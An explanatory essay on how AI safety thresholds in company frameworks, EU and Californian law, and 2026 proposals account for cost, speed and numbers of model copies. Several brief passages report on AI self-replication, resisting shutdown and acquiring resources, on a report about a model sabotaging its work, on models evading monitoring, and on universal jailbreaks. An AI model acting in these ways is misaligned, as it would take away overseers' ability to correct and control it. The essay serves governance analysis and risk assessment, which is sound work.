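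Low prices and good test results may not be enough to transform the economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks, while AI's economic impact remained small. This fits Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument that transformative AGI requires much more than impressive AI, but it suggests that price was not the main obstacle.

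Applying the same dollar limit to every job also has odd results. An AI engineer that cost 100 dollars an hour would fail, although it would be cheaper than a human at METR's rate. An AI clerk that cost 20 dollars an hour would pass, even in a country where clerks earn 5. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit high, above what 90% of the world's workers earn, so that their forecast wouldn't depend on a technicality. The survey's wording, "more cheaply than human workers", avoids this problem because the limit for each task depends on the cost of the people who do it.

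Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also limit their forecast to threats that require an enormous amount of ordinary work. They accept that cost is irrelevant when one exceptional act is enough to cause the harm, so their estimate of less than 1% doesn't apply to a single, very expensive AI system that designs a weapon.

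## Cost, speed and staff numbers in company safety frameworks

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each have capability thresholds for AI that can do AI research. Like the Automated Coder milestone, these thresholds compare AI with a company's own staff, but reaching one also calls for safety measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halt further development at the highest level of self-improvement until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Google recommends its strictest protection against theft for AI that can fully automate research. The way a threshold's definition treats cost can therefore determine when a company has to act.

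### Replacing researchers at a stated price

Google's automation level covers a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has a looser cost limit. Anthropic's models reach its threshold if they could fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)", which presumably means the AI may cost up to five times as much as the staff.

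METR's rate for skilled labor is $150 an hour. At that rate, Google's limit would be around $150 for each hour of human work replaced, and Anthropic's would be $750. For 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, Google's limit would be around $300 million a year and Anthropic's would be $1.5 billion. Both are far looser than the limit for the superhuman coder, which was about 51 cents per hour of the best engineer's work in the earlier example.

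The difference between the two companies' limits could mean about a year of extra warning. Suppose an AI system could do every researcher's job but cost about eight times as much as a person, like the slow system in the first example. It would reach neither threshold. If its cost fell fivefold each year, it would meet Anthropic's limit after about four months and match the cost of human staff after about 16.

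Neither company says which costs count. Google's term "all-inclusive" suggests more than the price of tokens, while Anthropic's clause has no such term. The choice of costs matters because experiments can cost much more than the researcher's time. If an AI uses $900 of inference to do work for which a person earns $150, it costs six times as much and fails Anthropic's test. If each also needs $900 of experiments and those count, the totals are $1,800 and $1,050, so the AI costs only 1.7 times as much and passes easily.

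The two clauses also cover different amounts of work. To meet its threshold, Anthropic would need enough chips to replace its whole research staff, so the number of copies required grows as the company hires. Google's clause covers "any team", so a model that could do every team's work might qualify even if Google had only enough chips to replace one team at a time.

Neither clause specifies a speed, though a system that took three years to finish a one-year project would hardly be a full substitute for the people who now do it. Both clauses describe what a model could do, not whether a company has replaced anyone, so they mostly follow Morris and colleagues' principle of rating potential, even though they include cost.

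Anthropic also uses this threshold to define a "highly capable" model. Its regular risk reports need outside review when they cover a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing such a model, it also promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A model that could replace the staff at six times their cost wouldn't trigger these commitments, unless it also sped up AI progress enough to meet a separate test.

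### An assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds don't include a price. A model reaches the "High" level if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, the model's impact would have to equal the help of 1,000 such engineers. Cost matters indirectly, because a model that OpenAI could afford to run for only ten researchers wouldn't have this impact.

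The number of agents could determine whether OpenAI reaches this level. In August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent-workday were worth a third of a good engineer's day, this would amount to about one assistant per researcher. If it were worth a tenth, OpenAI could get nearly the same amount of help by running three times as many agents, without improving the model.

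That calculation is only a rough guide, since each extra agent adds less than the one before. Use also varies widely among researchers, so an average of one assistant per researcher might not mean that every researcher had one.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches that level if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and OpenAI can sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed.

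The test for a superhuman research scientist has no limit on cost and no minimum number of copies, so one extremely expensive agent could meet it. The test based on speed would probably require many affordable copies or a few very fast ones.

The table compares the thresholds. A dash means that the company sets no requirement.

| Threshold | What AI must do | Cost | Pace of progress | Amount of work |
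|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, automation | Automate any team working on AI capabilities | About the same as the team | – | One team's |
| Google, acceleration | Speed up AI development | – | Substantially faster than in the past | – |
| Anthropic, replacement | Replace all research scientists and engineers | Within a factor of 5 | – | The whole research staff's |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Plausibly cause much of the speedup | – | Twice as fast as without AI's help | – |
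| OpenAI, High | Help as much as a mid-career engineer | – | – | One assistant per researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical (ability) | Outdo human research scientists | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | Produce a new generation of models | – | Five times as fast as in 2024, for several months | – |

### From self-copying to staff costs

Early frameworks focused more on AI that could copy itself. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", broadly the ability of an AI system to obtain resources, run further copies of itself and adapt to obstacles. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the policy so that this ability would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. It had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind weren't dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

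The same update added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capabilities. Its summaries of these changes don't include a price. The factor of 5 was in the policy by version 3.1 in April 2026, soon after a complete rewrite in February. By then the comparison was with the entire research staff, a much higher bar than entry-level work.

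Google's cost clause is older. The September 2025 version of Google's framework has exactly the same wording as the version of April 2026.

In the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) treated self-improvement and self-copying as parts of one category, "model autonomy". It separated them in April 2025. Self-copying is now a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The category covers a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, obtain resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm.

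This definition doesn't mention cost, but meeting it depends partly on the price of computing, because copies that don't steal computing power have to earn enough to pay for it.

Anthropic's first policy also required evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a model. In 2024 Anthropic replaced this and other specific rules with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. That fits the purpose of a safety test better, but it makes results harder to compare because the amount of compute can change with each test. Google's April 2026 version added that evaluators should supply an appropriate amount of inference compute, but it didn't specify how much.

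### How a measure of progress takes in cost and copies

A threshold for the pace of AI progress doesn't have to include cost or the number of copies, because both affect the pace. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 researchers, running 10,000 cheap copies raised research labor 11-fold, while running 100 costlier copies raised it by 10%. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of research labor and the company has enough chips for experiments, the cheap copies would make progress 3.3 times as fast. That would meet Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but not OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speedup. The costlier copies would speed up progress by 5%.

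Under these assumptions, the company would need 3,000 copies to double the pace and 24,000 to increase it fivefold. An evaluator who measured the pace directly wouldn't need to know the price of a copy or how many copies equal one researcher.

However, Anthropic has had trouble defining the pace. An earlier version of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the first, which is harder to achieve because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the results.

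Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. Progress at twice that pace would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. By the same arithmetic, five times the pace would mean about a 59,000-fold increase.

In July Anthropic changed the comparison again. The April version required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help. The July version also requires it to be twice the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the pace of progress in half, but help from AI kept it at its old level. That would meet this part of the test under the April version but not under the July one.

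Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might continue at the same rate instead of accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. The change makes sense for that purpose, but it is less suited to deciding how well to protect a model from theft, because a thief with plenty of chips would gain as much from the model even if Anthropic were short of them.

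A company might also double its rate of progress by buying chips or hiring people, so Anthropic requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the speedup. An evaluator can't settle this by measuring the pace alone, because it depends on how fast progress would have been without the automation.

The biggest weakness of these measures is that they can detect a danger late. Google's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development, so a model can reach it only after the speedup has happened. If Google trained a model capable of this but left it unused, the level wouldn't apply, even though somebody who stole the model could use it. Anthropic's wording is better here because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects.

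A company can measure the outcome for AI research by watching its own progress before any catastrophe happens. For biological weapons, it would have to wait for an attack. Google argues that outsiders may try much harder than its evaluators to get dangerous help from a model, but that it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Its own rate of progress is therefore useful evidence.

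### Why biological thresholds have no price

None of the three companies limits the cost of the AI in its biological thresholds. The thresholds mostly describe the people the AI would help. OpenAI's High level refers to novices with basic technical training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat, and Google's level refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

Anthropic has one threshold for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another for well-resourced teams that want to develop new weapons. Its example of such a team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top programs. A model reaches the second threshold if the team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

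The attacker's budget loosely limits how much the AI can cost. A team with 3 million dollars couldn't use a model that cost 10 million dollars per weapon design. But this limit would rarely matter for questions and advice. Even if each answer cost 1,500 dollars, the highest figure in the earlier example of heavy inference, the team could ask 1,000 questions for half its budget.

Extra copies are also less useful here than in AI research. Once a model can supply the expertise these attackers lack, a thousand more copies may do little to speed up the laboratory work. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons to focus on scarce human expertise, which it considers the main barrier.

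The number of people who can use the model matters more. Anthropic said in a 2025 revision that its main biological threat models involve many users having access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on many different requests, was more likely to cause this than theft. A low price would increase the danger by letting more people use the model.

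### Scale without numbers in hacking thresholds

Cyberattacks depend more on price and scale, but the hacking thresholds include no figures for either. OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The danger at that level is more attacks like today's. OpenAI's Critical level is about what a model can achieve, such as finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

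Google's hacking level covers a model that gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A lower price can raise expected harm because it depends on the number of attacks as well as the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of causing 5 billion dollars of damage. If attackers can afford ten attempts, the expected damage is 500 million dollars. If a cheaper model lets them make 1,000 attempts at the same odds, the expected damage is 50 billion dollars.

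OpenAI considers cost and scale more directly when it decides which dangers to track. One requirement is that the harm be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker couldn't cause it at the same scale and cost with tools from around 2021 and no advanced AI. A harm can therefore count as new because AI makes it much cheaper to cause.

The personalized scam from the earlier example would probably meet this requirement. It would fail another, because OpenAI tracks only harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

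### Criticism of OpenAI's threshold

A May 2026 post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's Critical level would take effect too late. If AI progress became five times as fast and OpenAI waited several months to confirm it, about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the level took effect. The post contrasts this fivefold speed-up with Anthropic's twofold threshold.

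The figure of three years depends on how long "several months" is. At five times the old pace, seven months would bring 35 months of progress, but three months would bring only 15. OpenAI doesn't specify the number of months, which supports another complaint in the post, that nobody can measure whether a company has reached the threshold. OpenAI also doesn't define a generation of models or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent.

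The complaint about lateness is fair for the speed test but less fair for OpenAI's framework as a whole. The Critical level also covers a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI could in principle identify before progress speeds up. The High level is meant to come even earlier, and OpenAI says it needs to have made significant progress on safety and security by then.

The comparison with Anthropic is also incomplete because OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level, whereas Anthropic may continue in some circumstances. A company might reasonably set a higher threshold for a more drastic response, but a high threshold is of little use if the danger arises before the company reaches it.

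The post also criticizes OpenAI for judging its own models. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (a report on the model's abilities and safety), self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports outside tests of biological abilities, by the nonprofit SecureBio, and of hacking, by Irregular, but OpenAI ran all five self-improvement tests itself.

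The post proposes instead that companies halt when an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon has passed two months, or about 330 hours of human work (eight working weeks). This would be much easier to check than a fivefold speedup, and it could give an earlier warning because the AI wouldn't have to be cheap to trigger it. But the time horizon mainly covers software tasks, depends on the budget for each attempt, and doesn't account for how many copies a company can run.

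One commenter on the post agrees that an immediate pause would be ideal but thinks a red line set in the future is more politically acceptable.

### How companies judged their models in 2026

In February 2026, shortly before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

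Anthropic didn't mention cost when it explained this decision. The main obstacle was probably the model's limited ability, since copies of the same model wrote Carlini's compiler cheaply but struggled to fix its last bugs.

Similarly, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, but found that none reached High in self-improvement.

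GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better on OpenAI's self-improvement tests. One test uses 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's result but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of the High level.

Other tests measured whether Astra could write faster code for OpenAI's own chips, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model, and solve practical machine learning problems. Some of these tests limit the resources for experiments. For example, the test of improving an existing model gives the agent one Nvidia H100 chip for five hours. But none of the tests requires the agent to do the work more cheaply than a person.

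The tests therefore don't fully measure what the threshold describes. A model that fixed all 41 faults at $10,000 each would get a perfect score, but OpenAI might not be able to afford to give every researcher that much help. A cheaper model that fixed 30 of them might have more impact on the company's research. OpenAI's records of how much its researchers use agents, and how often the agents succeed, would be more direct evidence of whether the company had reached the High level.

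Cost mattered more in OpenAI's assessment of hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in that category. When planning safeguards, OpenAI considered whether the model reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for attacks such as disrupting critical infrastructure. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

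The Critical rating didn't depend on price. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used, well-protected web browser and let it use up to 64 subagents (helper agents that can work on parts of a task). Astra took 29 hours to find a way into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An evaluator who allowed only one agent and a single day might have missed this ability.

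## Laws and proposed limits that count compute, users or model quality

Laws on advanced AI mostly use the amount of training computation to determine which models need extra oversight. Some also use a developer's revenue or number of users, but none sets a limit on price, speed or number of copies. In late 2026, researchers and company leaders proposed other limits, based on how well a model predicts text or on how a company uses its chips.

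### Training compute in European and Californian law

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could cause harm on a very large scale. As Ord explains, it identifies these models by a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of advanced AI, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It also has a revenue test, so only developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars have to publish a safety framework.

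A developer can estimate training compute before finishing a model, which makes these thresholds easy to apply. But the thresholds are a poor guide to how many copies of a model can run. Chips that trained a model on D tokens in T seconds can later generate about 3D/T tokens per second, whatever the model's size. The table applies this to two hypothetical models, each trained for 100 days.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
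|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| Training data | 17 trillion tokens | 170 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | about 10^26 operations | about 10^26 operations |
| Output of the training chips | 5.9 million tokens per second | 59 million tokens per second |

The law treats the two models alike, although ten times as many copies of the smaller one can run on the same chips. Developers have been moving toward smaller models trained on more data. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the ratio of models' active parameters to the number the Chinchilla rule recommends has been falling by about 42% a year. Developers can therefore usually run more copies of a model that only just reaches the threshold than they could in the past.

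The thresholds may also miss some of the most capable models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If those figures cover all the training that SB 53 counts, these models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic could still have duties under the law if it has trained any other model above the threshold.

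### Counting users

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, test results, autonomy and how widely people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is another criterion.

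These criteria are the closest the Act comes to measuring deployable labor, but they count a business that runs 10,000 agents as one user, the same as a business that asks a model a few questions a day. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no registered users, even if it does more work than the staff, and someone who steals the weights would not be counted either. User numbers are more informative about threats that depend on many people having access, such as the biological threats that most concern Anthropic.

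The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice puts more emphasis on scale. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Ord notes that it requires them to account for inference compute. It also calls for companies to give evaluators enough computing power for long, repeated and parallel test runs. Its list of possible sources of risk includes the number of users and a model's scalability, with fast inference and parallel operation as examples.

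A developer that follows the Code has to consider speed and copies, but the Code gives no figures for either. Developers define their own risk tiers, which must describe capabilities and may include other measures, such as the number of copies that can run.

### Does inference scaling defeat training-compute thresholds?

Ord argues that a developer or user could stay below a training compute threshold and make up the difference by using more compute when the model runs. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference and performs as well as one trained with 10^27. The European and Californian thresholds both fall between those two amounts of training compute. Ord expects this to happen first on a few important tasks, for which a user might be willing to use 100,000 times more inference.

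Ruiloba Portilla replied in August 2026, in an analysis written during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The views are Ruiloba Portilla's own, but the question is important for the team's proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and oversight above 10^22, and ban post-training (later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning) above 10^23. If inference could make up for a thousandfold difference in training, a permitted model could be as capable as one trained with compute far above the limit.

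The reply uses public benchmark results, grouped by each model's training compute. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 operations needed about ten times as many tokens to match those trained with 10^24 to 10^25. The factor was about 14 in the GPQA Diamond comparison described earlier, and scores plateaued in every period.

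The two sides roughly agree on how much extra inference makes up for a cut in training compute. If each tenfold cut takes 14 times more inference, a thousandfold cut takes about 3,000 times more. Ruiloba Portilla also gives a higher rate of 25 times more inference for each tenfold cut, which doesn't match the token counts but would imply a factor of about 16,000. Ord's figure of 10,000 is between the two. The two sides disagree about whether one model can keep improving over such a large increase in inference, and the plateaus suggest that it usually can't.

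This is good evidence against Ord's example on science and mathematics questions, which make up most of the data, but weaker evidence on hacking. Ruiloba Portilla looked at single runs and didn't study repeated attempts, which can help much more when a computer can check each result, as in software repair. The training compute of most closed models is also only estimated, and there are too few results to tell whether the plateaus are moving for a given amount of training.

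Ord concedes that inference scaling often reaches a plateau, that models with more training can also use extra inference, and that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. Ord therefore doesn't think governments necessarily have to abandon the thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla concedes that the thresholds should allow for some gain from inference, and that newer models generally keep improving up to larger token budgets.

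Ruiloba Portilla finds it harder to dismiss Ord's argument about inference used during training, in which each model's best results help train its successor. This method becomes more attractive as inference gets cheaper, and Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold with a different way of averaging that leaves out an unusual group of results. The data don't show whether companies are using the method successfully. Under the EU Act, inference used this way counts as training compute, but Ord points out that the threshold requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market. A company could keep a much better model for its own use without outsiders knowing.

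Using extra inference to get around a training-compute threshold is expensive, which limits the threats it makes possible. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a thousandth of the training compute has about a 32nd of the parameters, so each token costs about a 32nd as much. If the smaller model needs 10,000 times as many tokens, each task costs about 300 times as much as it would with the larger model. An attacker who needs one answer might accept that, but it would be a very expensive way to supply the labor of a million workers.

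One fix Ord considers is to add a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to reason at length, though this would complicate the rules. The other is to test what models can do with a large inference budget. The EU could do this under its existing powers to designate models, but California would have to change its law.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit based on model quality. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, where lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

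In the OpenAI proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each step up, and suggested perplexity as a measure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

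Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute. A company that learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute may fall below a compute threshold, but the model's perplexity stays the same. Such gains may be happening quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the faster decline came from the way OpenAI measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample was small.

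Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but objected to using perplexity alone, because it measures a model after pretraining on a large body of text and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, 2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

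OpenAI's history supports this objection. Mowshowitz finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have prevented little of the progress between the two models.

Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Companies could also change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this, but they would probably miss some subtler changes.

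Different companies' models are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would appear closer to a limit on loss per token than an equally good OpenAI model. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test.

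Even a perfect measure of perplexity would not capture cost, speed or the number of copies. Suppose a company has a model exactly at the limit and enough chips to run 50,000 copies. It buys 20 times as many chips and then cuts the computing power each copy needs to a tenth, so it can run 10 million. If it also makes each copy five times as fast without using more chips, it has 1,000 times as much AI labor. The company is still within the limit because the model predicts text no better than before.

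Pachocki's proposal is mainly about new abilities that developers don't yet know how to monitor, so it doesn't fail by his own standard. But a perplexity limit can't be the only protection against threats that depend on large amounts of labor. Larsen and colleagues think current pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They support the limit anyway, because it would slow progress and companies could add other measures later.

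Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure would reflect the effect of cheaper or more numerous copies, much as the company thresholds for the pace of progress do.

### Reporting and limiting what chips do

A more direct way to limit the number of copies is to limit the computing power available for running them. The first step would be to find out how companies use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how companies allocate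 computing power and how much AI research is done by AI systems.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use at most 15% of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable. The computing power used by AI agents doing that research would presumably count toward the 15%, so the cap would limit how many copies could work on it, however capable each copy was.

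The limit would not restrict copies doing other work. In an illustration with a slightly looser limit, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's computing power, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers could then run about 2.7 times as many copies. That might be a good trade if the main danger is runaway AI research, but a bad one if the main danger is mass fraud.

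The computing power allowed under a percentage cap also grows as the company does. Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising about fourfold a year. If its computing power grew as fast, 15% of next year's total would equal 60% of this year's, close to the illustration's 64% before any limit. This fits Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

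The main practical difficulty is cheating. A company could do forbidden research on chips that auditors don't know about, which Lifland considers the basic way around almost any such limit. Another version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would have companies log the chip-hours of every workload and separate internal from external inference. Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheaters could defeat simple logging, but think further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap could use 21%.

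It can also be hard to say what counts as capabilities research. A company might improve a coding agent for its customers and then use the same agent to build its next model. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work toward the cap than leave out work that speeds up AI progress.

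Another option is to restrict when companies may use a new model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Under such a rule, no copies of the model can do this research during the waiting period, and any number can do it afterward. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

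*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a stricter version, a freeze, in which regulators would choose a capability level and companies couldn't use any model above it for AI research. The level would describe the model, and a separate rule would control how much work the model may do. The post rates compute caps as about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better, and favors combining them if politically possible. Lifland points out that waiting periods also need audits of computing power, since a company could otherwise run the restricted model on unmonitored chips.

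## Why cost and copy counts fit badly into a level, and how a threshold can include them

A rule that limits cost or sets a number of copies has to measure them, but neither is a fixed property of a model, and people can disagree about what to count. Careful drafting solves most of these problems, usually by making the rule longer and narrower.

### A price can change when the model doesn't

Suppose a level covers models that can do a certain engineering job for at most 100 dollars. One model needs 30 chip-hours for the job, and its developer charges 180 dollars. If the developer halves the price to 90 dollars to attract customers, the model reaches the level, although it has the same weights and uses the same chips. A developer could also avoid the level by charging more.

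It would be better to measure the job in chip-hours and convert them to money at a reference price, such as the average rent for a particular chip over the past year. At 3 dollars per chip-hour, the job's 30 chip-hours cost 90 dollars, so the model qualifies whatever its developer charges. If engineers then cut the job to 15 chip-hours, the cost would fall to 45 dollars. The weights would not change, but the same chips could do twice as much work, which matters for threats that depend on labor.

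Rents can also rise. At 6 dollars per chip-hour, the job would cost 180 dollars and the model would drop out of the level. That would be a poor reason to remove safeguards, because the rent might soon fall again, and anyone who stole the weights while the safeguards were off would still have them. The rule could keep a model at the highest level it has reached until a new review finds good reason to lower it.

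### The same model in different hands

Suppose each copy of a model needs four chips, which together rent for 10 dollars an hour. A laboratory with 400,000 chips could run 100,000 copies. A state that spent 1 billion dollars a year renting chips could run about 11,400. A criminal group with 100,000 dollars a month could run 13. Working around the clock at human speed, those 13 copies would do the work of about 55 full-time people. If a level required the labor of 1,000 engineers, the model would reach it when run by the laboratory or the state, but not when run by the criminal group.

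The rule therefore has to name an actor, and a budget isn't always enough to describe one. A group that broke into a data center might run thousands of copies without paying until it was detected. A safer rule specifies both how much the actor could spend and how many chips it could use.

The right actor to consider depends on the threat. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers worry particularly that AI could give poorly resourced groups weapons that previously only a few well-resourced groups could make. The laboratory's 100,000 copies are irrelevant to that threat but central to automated AI research.

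### Which people, and at what wage

A limit such as "five times human cost" depends on which humans the system is compared with. Suppose an engineer costs an employer 150 dollars an hour in one country and 30 in another. An AI system that costs 100 dollars for each hour of work it replaces is cheaper than the first engineer and more than three times as expensive as the second. METR recommends using the wage of the people who would ordinarily work on the problem. For automated AI research, those people are the AI company's own staff.

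AI could also change the wage. If AI took over so much engineering that engineers' pay fell by half, a system that used to cost four times as much as an engineer would cost eight times as much. It would then exceed a limit of five times an engineer's pay, even though its cost and capabilities hadn't changed. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a similar choice about how much risk to accept. It says a fixed baseline is consistent, while one that moves with the rest of the industry can let risk build up gradually, which it calls "risk creep". For wages, a fixed baseline adjusted for inflation seems better.

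The threshold also needs to specify the date of the human team's tools. Otherwise, every improvement in AI would make the team harder to match, because researchers who already use AI would get more done in an hour. Anthropic deals with this in its threshold for new biological weapons by comparing the attackers with a team that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023.

### What "all-inclusive" includes

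Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours at 150 dollars an hour, plus 3,000 dollars of experiments. An AI system uses 500 dollars of tokens and 3,000 dollars of experiments per attempt, and it succeeds one time in four. A person needs two hours to check each attempt. The table adds one kind of cost at a time.

| Costs included | AI system | Person | AI cost as a multiple of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
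| Tokens for one attempt, and wages | 500 dollars | 6,000 dollars | 0.08 |
| Also failed attempts | 2,000 dollars | 6,000 dollars | 0.33 |
| Also checking | 3,200 dollars | 6,000 dollars | 0.53 |
| Also experiments | 15,200 dollars | 9,000 dollars | 1.7 |

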